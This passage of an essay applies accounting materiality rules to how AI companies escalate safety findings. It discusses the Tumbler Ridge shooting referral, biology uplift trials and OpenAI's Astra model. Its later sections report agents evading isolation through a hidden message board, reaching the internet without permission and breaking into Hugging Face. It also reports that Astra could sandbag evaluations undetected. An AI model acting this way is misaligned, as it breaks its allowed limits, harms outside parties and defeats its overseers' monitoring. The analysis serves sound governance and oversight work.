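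OpenAI's "holistic judgment" about thresholds is even vaguer. The company says it reflects "the totality of available evidence". Evaluators should consider all the evidence and discount badly designed tests, but the phrase doesn't rule out any conclusion. An outsider who had seen all the evidence and thought the decision absurd still couldn't show that it broke the policy.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local school before killing herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reported that another 27 people were wounded. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and not told the police.

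This case concerned a user, not a model's capability, so no capability threshold applied. But OpenAI's staff still had to decide whether to report alarming but ambiguous evidence to a public authority, and their test consisted of a few qualitative words.

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) gave the first account of that decision. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence, and an automated system flagged her messages. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. A spokeswoman said that a referral required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the messages had not met this standard. The company also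 weighs users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

Who made the decision is still disputed. In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them with Altman's approval. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon also denied that public relations played any part, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him.

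On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, except those about weapons and explosives, be released on 8 December (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). They should make it easier to judge how alarming the messages were, but they won't settle who overruled whom.

OpenAI has been clearer about how it changed the test. Ann O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that reviewers who looked at the account in June 2025 had not seen "credible and imminent planning". Since then, experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had helped OpenAI make its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to see a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote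 that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

She still described the standard as "an imminent and credible risk", and the company used the same words in a public statement in April. The wording had hardly changed, but reviewers now needed different evidence to apply it, so the answer for the same account went from no to yes. An outsider who had read only the phrase could not have predicted either answer.

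The word "imminent" also caused a problem. The attack came eight months after the review, so the leaders were right that it was not imminent in the ordinary sense of the word. But waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense if someone keeps watching it, and OpenAI lost its best way of doing that when it banned the account. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the police had named her.

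O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria before the attack. If it had also reviewed the accounts it had already banned, it might have referred this one in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked for a similar review, in which OpenAI would reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year. A company that loosens its criteria for reporting a capability finding should also reconsider the findings it has already set aside.

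### What the reviewers could have known

The reviewers saw the June messages, which are very easy to read as a warning now, among many others from people who wrote about guns and never hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 such accounts a year and that five of the users will go on to attack someone. A very good team might recognise four of the five and wrongly suspect only one per cent of the rest. It would still send the police about 104 names, and about 100 of those people would be harmless. Some would be teenagers writing fiction, and a visit from armed officers could do them real harm.

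That doesn't show the decision was right. Some people who read the messages at the time wanted to call the police, so the case for a referral did not depend on hindsight. But it would be unfair to judge them, or the leaders who disagreed, by anything Van Rootselaar typed into the second account. Altman's apology in April and O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account are weak evidence that the decision was wrong, because both came after the attack.

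The Journal also reported that the local police already knew Van Rootselaar, having visited her home several times over mental health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers did not know this history when they read her messages, and the police had not seen the messages. In the terms of the TSC case, the messages might have greatly altered the police's total mix of information, and OpenAI could not have known that. This is a good reason to set a lower threshold for reporting to someone who has the rest of the evidence. However, the police might have visited again and changed nothing.

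### Whoever judges may lose by finding it

A finance director who calls an error material has to announce that accounts he approved were wrong, which may lower his company's share price and lose him a bonus. If Calder's chief executive agrees that a biology result is important, he has to explain a late launch to his customers. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps to run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that the people who examine the safety systems also make money from them.

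The incentive can influence honest people. Acito and colleagues found only limited evidence that managers had manipulated their explanations, although some had argued aggressively. Anyone can check a percentage, but it is much harder to prove that a manager gave too little weight to a change in trend, and the manager may not realise it.

People may be especially forgiving of mistakes they have already approved. In the wider set of corrections, the error exceeded five per cent of earnings in 12.6 per cent of years when companies corrected it in the current year's accounts, compared with 25.9 per cent when they revised earlier years instead. Acito and colleagues suggest that auditors are more lenient about the past. A plausible reason is that the auditor has usually signed the earlier accounts and would have to admit that they were wrong. A safety team that cleared a model in March will find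 it similarly hard to decide in June that it had been dangerous all along.

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". These questions are reasonable and probably prevent some pointless quarrels. But good intent and debate don't rule out a badly biased decision; about a dozen people debated Van Rootselaar's account, for example.

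After a disaster, the incentive can shift towards reporting too much. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline, as Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. Reviewers might now recognise threats they used to miss, or they might refer anything doubtful because nobody wants to be responsible for the next Tumbler Ridge. Outsiders can't tell without knowing how many referrals OpenAI made before, or how many proved useful. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that the better response was to make AI companies more open about what they do.

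### Written reasons and a second judge

The simplest remedy is to require anyone who sets a finding aside to write down why that same day. Acito and colleagues could identify suspect claims about low profits only because managers had put the claims in writing and other people could compare them with the accounts. They also warned that companies may have improved their reasoning after the SEC asked for it, so it matters when the reasons are written. A form also helps, because it shows what the writer left out. Among the explanations that skipped at least one of the SEC's nine circumstances, 79 per cent did not address whether the figure was an exact count.

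The reasons should include what would change the writer's mind. OpenAI already does something like this when it accepts a model's risks. It records a justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". In June 2025 a reviewer could have written that the threat was not imminent, and that someone should look again if the user opened another account or if the company changed its criteria, which it did within months.

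Writing reasons down does little if nobody reads them, so a second person should check the judgement. The SEC checks such judgements in company accounts, but rarely. It queried 4.2 per cent of the 2,748 corrections and challenged roughly 17. The threat of an SEC letter may have made other managers more careful, though the study can't measure that.

The rule for handling disagreement between the two judges matters a great deal. Suppose each independently misses 30 per cent of serious findings and wrongly flags 10 per cent of trivial ones. If either can send a finding up alone, the pair will miss only 9 per cent of serious findings but will flag 19 per cent of trivial ones. If both have to agree, they will miss 51 per cent of serious findings, which is worse than having one judge.

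Two judges who share an employer and a launch date will not be fully independent, so the real improvement would be smaller. An outsider would help more, but outsiders usually review the rules rather than individual cases. In April Solomon announced that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's protocols, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The institute could tell OpenAI that its criteria were too strict, but that would not have provided a second reader for the case in June 2025. Letting outsiders read a user's private conversations also harms the user's privacy. A virology score does not raise this problem, although the questions and answers may need protection for security reasons.

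### Factors that can only raise an item

A company can also stop people from using qualitative factors to excuse findings from escalation by allowing those factors to count only in favor of escalating. It would escalate every score above the warning line, even one that fits the trend, and would also escalate a score below the line if it breaks the trend. Sara Lee could not have used most of its 13 pages under such a rule. The company would also have to remove from its list of factors whether a figure is exact or estimated, since people would mainly use that to excuse rough results.

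One-way factors can easily produce more reports than the recipients can handle. Suppose each of nine factors applies to one trivial finding in ten, independently of the others. At least one factor will then apply to 61 per cent of trivial findings, and Calder, which has about 300 unusual results a month, will send up more than 180 of them. With three factors it would send up about 80, which is still far too many for a board, but a safety team could read 80 short notes. Calder should therefore choose a few factors that rarely apply to trivial findings, and let them trigger a closer look by the safety team rather than a report to the directors.

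Disagreement among the people who have read the evidence would be a good trigger for escalation. It is easy to detect, and a manager who wants to avoid escalating a finding can't easily deny it. It would have applied to Van Rootselaar's account, because some employees wanted to call the police and the leaders did not. The case would then have gone to someone outside that chain of command, who might still have decided against a referral.

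## Findings that cannot rule a capability out

Numerical cut-offs and qualitative factors are most useful when testers know roughly what a model can do, but often they don't. Weeks of testing can fail to establish whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and somebody then has to decide whether that uncertainty is worth raising with the board.

### Shown, ruled out or neither

A company has shown a capability if it has good evidence that the model has it. It has ruled the capability out if it has shown, with enough confidence, that the model has not reached the threshold. Very often it has done neither, and people easily mistake this for ruling the capability out, even though a company can truthfully say it found no evidence of a capability when nobody has tested the model.

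Suppose Calder decided before its uplift study that a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate would be dangerous. In the study, 12 of 40 novices succeed with the model and 8 of 40 without it, a rise of 10 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 29. Calder hasn't shown a dangerous rise or ruled one out. If 26 of the 40 had succeeded with the model, the interval would run from a rise of 26 points to a rise of 64, and Calder would have shown a dangerous rise.

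With 400 people in each group and success rates of 30 and 20 per cent, the interval would narrow to between 4 and 16 points. The result would be statistically significant, but Calder could rule out a rise of 20 points. A director who heard only that the small study was "not significant" and the large one "significant" would worry more about the large study, even though only the small one leaves a 20-point rise possible.

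### Why tests leave the question open

Small samples are the easiest of these causes to quantify. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. It would have to fail about 300 times in a row to lower that upper limit to one per cent, and even that rate might be enough for a criminal who can run the model thousands of times. Running 300 attempts is feasible when a computer marks the answers, but not when each attempt takes a person eight weeks in a laboratory.

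A score is also a lower bound on a model's abilities, because testers have limited time to draw them out. This matters little for a weak model, which fails however much help it gets. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold, which is when executives most want an answer.

A model may also behave differently during a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its Astra model reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. This finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. But a company that knows its model can hide an ability has less reason to trust a low score.

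These problems weaken low scores far more than high ones, since a model can conceal an ability but can't fake a working break-in. Tests of any model near a threshold will therefore often be inconclusive. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. That approach settles which safeguards the model needs, but not who should be told about the uncertainty.

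### Merger talks that might collapse

American courts have faced a similar problem with events that may never happen. In September 1976, officers and directors of Basic Incorporated began talking to Combustion Engineering about a merger. Over the next two years, Basic publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978, its board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down.

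In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on a balance between its probability and its magnitude for the company. The Court rejected Basic's argument that merger talks could not be material until the two companies had agreed on the deal's price and structure. Being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can become material early, even though most such talks probably fail.

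The Court said that board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations bear on the probability of a merger, while the sizes of the two companies and the likely premium over the market price bear on its magnitude. No single fact short of the completed deal is necessary or sufficient.

An AI company that tells its board about a capability only after its safety committee has declared a threshold reached is using much the same rule as Basic, and could defend it with the same arguments. One was that investors might mistake early talks for a finished deal. The Court replied, quoting a lower court, that this "assumes that investors are nitwits", and directors can presumably also understand that a finding is tentative. Another was that a clear rule is easier for managers to follow. The Court agreed, but thought that a test based on one fact would always cover too much or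 too little.

Basic's supporters also argued that secrecy protects negotiations. The Court replied that a reason for secrecy may affect whether a company has a duty to speak, but not whether the information is important. Similarly, a method for getting round an AI model's safeguards may be too dangerous to publish, but that does not make it immaterial or justify keeping its existence from the board.

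Basic v. Levinson is a limited guide to escalation. Basic was sued because it had publicly denied being in merger talks, and the Court noted that silence is not misleading unless a company has a duty to disclose. The Court also gave no formula for combining an event's probability with its magnitude, and sent the case back to the lower courts to reconsider.

### Too few cases for statistics

In *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court applied the materiality test to weak and incomplete evidence that a cold remedy caused loss of smell. Matrixx sold millions of its Zicam remedies between 1999 and 2003 and received between 12 and 23 reports of the problem (Brecher 2012, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). The trial court dismissed the investors' case because that number was not statistically significant, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the lack of statistical significance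 did not make the reports immaterial.

It also held that such reports alone were not enough. An investor had to show "something more", which could come from the source, content and context of the reports. Three medical professionals and researchers had raised the problem with Matrixx, and earlier studies had linked a related zinc compound to loss of smell. Zicam accounted for about 70 per cent of Matrixx's sales, and its customers could easily switch to another cold remedy. Matrixx had nevertheless called the allegations "completely unfounded and misleading" without doing its own research. When a television programme covered the reports in February 2004, the share price fell by almost a quarter.

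The ruling allowed the investors to continue their lawsuit but did not establish that Zicam had harmed anyone. *The Mattrix* (2011), a commentary on the law of scientific evidence, accepts the result but criticises the Court's remarks about causation. Some people lose their sense of smell without using Zicam, so the reports were weak evidence of causation without a comparison between users and non-users. Nobody had made that comparison, so there was nothing to test for statistical significance.

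This limits how far the ruling applies to AI. The board can learn nothing from the lack of a significant result if nobody has run a proper comparison. But if researchers have compared two groups and found no significant difference, that result is evidence, and its strength depends largely on how big a difference they could have detected.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the separate safety filters that would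 normally block dangerous answers.

The participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study mainly measured how many completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, as did five people without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

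The upper end of the interval would mean that AI raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. The trial therefore made a fivefold improvement look very unlikely but did not rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting far more people to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

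Some of the other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (P = 0.025). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated a 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

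These results are weaker than they look. The researchers analysed several tasks in more than one way, so one significant difference could easily be due to chance. A person who gets far into a task is counted at every step he has passed, so 21 out of 22 steps are not 21 independent pieces of evidence. However, nearly every result apart from the main one points towards a modest benefit, and it would be odd to ignore that completely.

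A company with a model in this trial had good reason to report it to its board, even though the main result was not cause for alarm.

 

The finding came from a careful randomised trial in which novices struggled to turn models' answers into laboratory work. Directors would want to know this if they had approved expensive safeguards because leading models were already beating specialists on virology questions. An item in the next regular report would have been enough, provided it gave the interval around the estimated effect. If the item had said only "no significant effect", most directors would have thought the trial had ruled out a danger when it had not.

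The item would also have needed a date, because companies had already released newer models by the time the researchers published in February 2026. The researchers warned against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More skilled users might have done better.

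### Weighing the cost of telling

The Supreme Court's balance of probability and magnitude leaves out the cost of a report and whether it would help. A simple rule can include both. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of that loss that telling the board would avert, and *C* the cost of telling the board.

If nobody tells the board, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If somebody does, the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*), but the company also pays *C*. Telling the board is therefore worthwhile when:

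*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Suppose Calder thinks there is a one per cent chance that its model can do something that would cause $500 million of harm, including harm to outsiders. Telling the directors would avert only a tenth of the loss on average, because they might do nothing or act too late. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $500 million × 0.1, or $500,000. If preparing and reading a note costs $20,000, Calder should send it. The benefit would still cover the cost if the chance were only one in 2,500.

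The same rule may not justify a stronger response. If a ten-week delay would avert half the loss but cost $30 million, its expected benefit is $2.5 million, so Calder should not delay. The chance of a real threat would have to exceed 12 per cent to justify the delay, compared with one in 2,500 to justify the note.

The value of *r* is close to zero for a finding that tells the directors nothing new, and it falls as a launch approaches because they can change less. The value of *p* should be the chance that AI helps enough to be dangerous. That chance is much smaller and less certain than the 85.5 per cent chance, given by the statistical model of Hong and colleagues, that AI helps at least a little with a typical task.

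The rule stops working when the loss is vast. If a pandemic killed a million people and Calder valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion. With *r* still at a tenth and a note still costing $20,000, Calder should tell the board about any threat whose chance of being real is above one in 50 million. Nobody can estimate a chance that small. A tester who guesses one in 10,000 will calculate a benefit of $100 million, and a colleague who guesses one in a billion will get $1,000. They can't tell from the evidence which of them is right, so Calder's decision would depend on a guess.

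With a loss that large, the rule would also delay the launch for any chance above about one in 170,000, and Calder could probably never get the chance below that. A manager who wanted to launch could avoid the delay by choosing a smaller *p*, and nobody could prove him wrong. The rule is therefore useful for limited losses that a company can estimate from experience, such as a break-in at a customer. For catastrophic losses, its main use is to show that the cost of a single note is hardly ever a good reason not to send it.

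Even then, *C* is not fixed. Each extra note takes attention from the others, so a rule that treats findings one at a time will understate the burden of sending hundreds. Calder could instead set aside time for a few doubtful findings and choose the most likely among those with similar stakes. People can often judge which of two threats is more likely even when they can't estimate the probability of either.

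### Astra

OpenAI had to act on this kind of doubt in August 2026. Its framework rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level for Astra. The conclusion rested on a few days of test results and on experts' assessments. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. (It had separately halted some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.)

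OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the test material might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor on these, and in the process found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also built working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

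This is strong evidence, though generalising from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems still took some judgement. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company declined to give a release date at a briefing that day. OpenAI released the model two days later, initially limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

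If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before acting, its staff would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for almost four more weeks. The August decision was reasonable given what the company knew at the time, because temporarily pausing some work was a modest disruption to accept for protection against a serious possibility. It would have been reasonable even if later tests had shown that the model was not Critical.

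OpenAI did not say in these announcements when its directors learned of the doubt. It was public by 7 August, so they could have read about it then. Directors who did would have had nearly four weeks to question the release, while any who heard only of the confirmed finding on 1 September would have had two days.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic had acted on a similar doubt more than a year earlier, under an older version of its safety policy. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to biological and other weapons. Some outside testers also told Anthropic that the model's behavior was different in kind from that of any model they had tested.

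Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The company could remove the safeguards later if further tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

After releasing its previous model, Anthropic decided to build the stronger protections for the next one whether or not it had established a need for them. It could therefore act on the doubt without first stopping to build safeguards, whereas OpenAI had to pause some of its work on Astra. However, Anthropic's new filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions.

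Claude Opus 4 was also among the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, which began the following month. The trial could not have settled Anthropic's question, because participants could switch between the three companies' models and the results were consistent with both a modest benefit and none. Waiting for the trial would have delayed Anthropic's decision on safeguards by nine months.

### Escalating everything

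One objection is that no test rules a capability out completely, so a company that escalates its doubts will soon escalate everything. Brecher raised a similar worry about the Matrixx ruling, that companies unsure what "something more" means might disclose too much and make it harder for investors to see what mattered. This was a plausible prediction, not a finding.

However, Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 shows that a company can act on doubt without treating every model the same way. Anthropic assessed a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at about the same time and concluded that, although it had also improved, it did not come close to the threshold. Some uncertainty remained about both models, as it does about every model, but specific results for Claude Opus 4 had removed the company's earlier reason for thinking the danger remote.

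A company could therefore tell its board when a capability moves from "ruled out" to "not ruled out", and after that only when something important changes. Even if OpenAI tested five new models a year and could not rule out any of the six thresholds in its Preparedness Framework for any of them, the board would get 30 notes a year. It would get far fewer, because most models would be well below some thresholds and already past others.

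The objection grows stronger over time. If models stay close to the biology threshold for years and no affordable study can settle the question, "we cannot rule it out" will become a standard phrase that directors skip. The phrase is also convenient for a company, because it can never be proved wrong and the company may use it to avoid paying for a better test. Calder's note to its board should therefore include what changed, which study could resolve the doubt, and when the result is due. If Calder has no plan to run that study, it should tell the directors that too.

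## Near misses and small signals that matter together

A tester who can't rule out a capability knows she has something to report. It is harder to notice that several minor events add up to something serious, or that an event that hurt nobody came close to disaster. Accountants judge small errors together as well as one by one, which they call aggregation. They also grade flaws in a company's controls by the damage each flaw could allow, whether or not it has allowed any. This makes the grades useful for near misses, events that exposed a dangerous weakness but caused little or no harm. OpenAI had warnings of both kinds before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

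### Adding up small errors

Suppose Harrow, the invented pump maker, makes a profit of $40 million in an ordinary year. Its auditor finds that the company has overvalued its inventory by $1.1 million, counted $900,000 of sales too early and left out a repair bill of $800,000. Each error is below $2 million, or five per cent of profit, but together they overstate profit by $2.8 million, or seven per cent.

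In their 1999 bulletin, the SEC's staff told companies to judge each error by itself first, and then to judge all of them together against every subtotal and total they affect. The order matters because errors can cancel out. If Harrow overstates both its sales and its expenses by $6 million, its profit is correct, but its accounts will mislead anyone who wants to know how many pumps it is selling. The staff wrote that a material error of this kind stays material even if another error hides its effect on profit. An AI company should likewise not let good results offset bad ones. If Calder's new model refuses more biology questions than the old one but slips out of its test environment more often, the improvement in biology doesn't make the escapes less worrying.

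Auditors can add up only the errors that somebody has written down, so American auditing standards require them to list every error they find, apart from the clearly trivial ones. A junior auditor who finds the missing repair bill in March has to put it on the list, but she doesn't have to decide whether it matters.

Errors can also build up over years. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) gives the example of a company that overstates its expenses by $20 a year for five years, so that its balance sheet ends up showing $100 more in debts than it owes. If any error above $50 were material, the accumulated error would be material even though each year's error was not.

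Before the bulletin, companies measured such an error in one of two ways. Under the "rollover" approach, a company counted only the $20 that arose in the current year, so it would never have to correct anything. Under the "iron curtain" approach, it counted the full $100 on the balance sheet at the end of the year. The SEC's staff knew of companies that had used the rollover approach until the error was so large that removing it would distort a year's profit. Some of them then argued that they should leave the error there permanently.

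The iron curtain approach can also miss an error. If the company removes the entire $100 in the fifth year, its balance sheet is correct, so the approach shows no error. But $80 of that correction belongs to earlier years, so that year's expenses are $80 too low.

The rollover approach gives the larger figure in the bulletin's other example, where a company has put $110 of this year's sales in last year's accounts and $50 of next year's sales in this year's. This year's sales are therefore $60 too low, while the amount customers owe at year-end is only $50 too high. With a cut-off of $55, the error would be material only under the rollover approach. The staff told companies to measure errors both ways and to correct the accounts if either figure was material.

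Someone on call who gets a security alert will naturally use something like the rollover approach, asking what just happened and whether it is bad enough to act on. To get the iron curtain figure, she would have to list everything unexplained that agents had ever done in the same system, including things colleagues had looked at and set aside.

Probabilities can help show how much several small signals matter together. Suppose Calder thinks there is a one per cent chance that its test environment has a serious leak. A tester then sees something odd that is five times as likely with a leak as without one. The chance rises to about 5 per cent, which a busy engineer might reasonably ignore. A second event of this kind raises it to 20 per cent, and a third to 56 per cent. If three people had each seen one event, they would all think a leak unlikely, but a colleague who knew about all three events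 would think it more likely than not.

This calculation works only if the events are independent. If one harmless software quirk could have caused all three, the second and third add very little evidence. Somebody therefore has to decide which findings belong together and whether the same harmless cause could explain them all. Drug regulators and others have their own rules for grouping findings.

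### Three grades of control flaw

Suppose one clerk at Harrow can both add a new supplier to the system and pay it. She handles $30 million a year and has never stolen anything. The accounts contain no errors to add up, but a less honest clerk could pay a lot of money to a company that doesn't exist.

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron's collapse to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The oversight board's standard for auditing a company's controls sorts flaws into three grades. The grade determines whom the auditor must tell, which can include the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts.

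| Grade | Meaning | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | A control does not let staff prevent or catch errors in good time | Management, in writing; the audit committee hears that management has received the list |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Management and the audit committee, in writing |
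| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that a material error will go uncaught | Management and the audit committee, in writing, before the auditor issues its report |

If a material weakness still exists at the end of the year, the company must disclose it to investors and cannot describe its controls as effective.

The auditor grades the clerk's job by how likely a false payment is to get through and how large it could be, even though she has never made one. A "reasonable possibility" is anything more than a remote chance, so this could well be a material weakness. The grade might be less severe if the finance director checked every large payment well enough to catch a material error. Several deficiencies that affect the same part of the accounts can together amount to a material weakness, so auditors have to add up flaws as well as errors.

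The definition of the middle grade, "significant deficiency", is rather circular, since a flaw qualifies if the directors ought to hear about it, and they are told because it qualifies. But the auditor still has to choose a grade, and once he has, management cannot decide that the directors needn't be told. The SEC's staff noted in 1999 that auditors already had to report both material weaknesses and lesser flaws, then called "reportable conditions", to the audit committee.

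An AI company could use the same grades for the barriers around its models. A material weakness would be a flaw that left a reasonable possibility of a model causing serious harm outside the company before anyone stopped it.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Over about ten weeks in 2026, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to isolate them, coordinated through an improvised message board, and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face while trying to pass tests. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

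An agent left the first message on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the message board and agents' unauthorised use of the internet. OpenAI does not identify the team in its report or say whom the team told.

Top executives may already have had a more general warning. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed them months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the Times, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

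The responders who investigated the 27 June alert also found the board, so at least two groups of staff had now seen it. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the ExploitGym test need not stop. The day before, the agents had taken administrator control of the software service behind the board, but OpenAI reports that responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, after the service had crashed.

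The security team recognized that this was a serious compromise and rebuilt the service within a day. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw the agents had used. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident still did not know about the message board, although responders had come across it eight days before the incident began.

On 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

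OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. Agents read the 956 stored secrets during that time. OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face only on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

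From then on, the teams reported regularly to OpenAI's executives, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The technical report does not give a date on which any director first heard about the warnings from May, June or early July. (Whether the law required OpenAI to tell a government is a separate question.)

### Applying the accounting tools

The table aggregates and grades what at least one person at OpenAI knew on each date. The grades are judgements, and those for May and June are debatable.

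| Date | What someone at OpenAI knew | Aggregation | Grading the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Record it; there is little to add it to | Significant deficiency: tell the board's safety committee |
| 27 June | Agents in a hacking test were using the board to move through the network | Second event on the same board: tell security and safety leaders | Probably a material weakness: tell the committee now |
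| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared service | Third event in the same system: tell the committee | Material weakness: tell the committee before tests resume |
| 19 July | The tool raised a new alert involving the same kind of service | Fourth event: stop the tests and look for outside victims | Material weakness, and the repair has failed |

Combining the teams' findings could first have made a difference on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. In ExploitGym, models are told to attack software, so an alert about suspicious activity could have looked like a sign that the test was working. But the message board had begun in training runs with ordinary tasks, including one in which an agent was looking for a missing file. Anyone who had traced the board back to May would have seen that the hacking test couldn't explain it. To trace it, the responders would have needed a shared list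 of unexplained findings that already included the other team's.

Another item may belong on that list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI also knew before the break-in that its agents were posting on the German wiki. Part of his evidence is that someone using OpenAI's network addresses visited the wiki just before the posts stopped. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish who at OpenAI knew or whether they told the security team.

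Grading would have worked earlier than aggregation because it doesn't depend on a second event. In late May, a barrier meant to keep powerful models off the internet had failed. The agents seemed to be looking for files, which was a fair reason for a lower grade. OpenAI also had other safeguards, but a backup safeguard lowers the grade only if it would catch a serious escape, and the monitors that read models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the July incident. A significant deficiency seems about right for May. By 27 June the agents were moving through the company's network, and it was hard to call the chance of serious harm remote.

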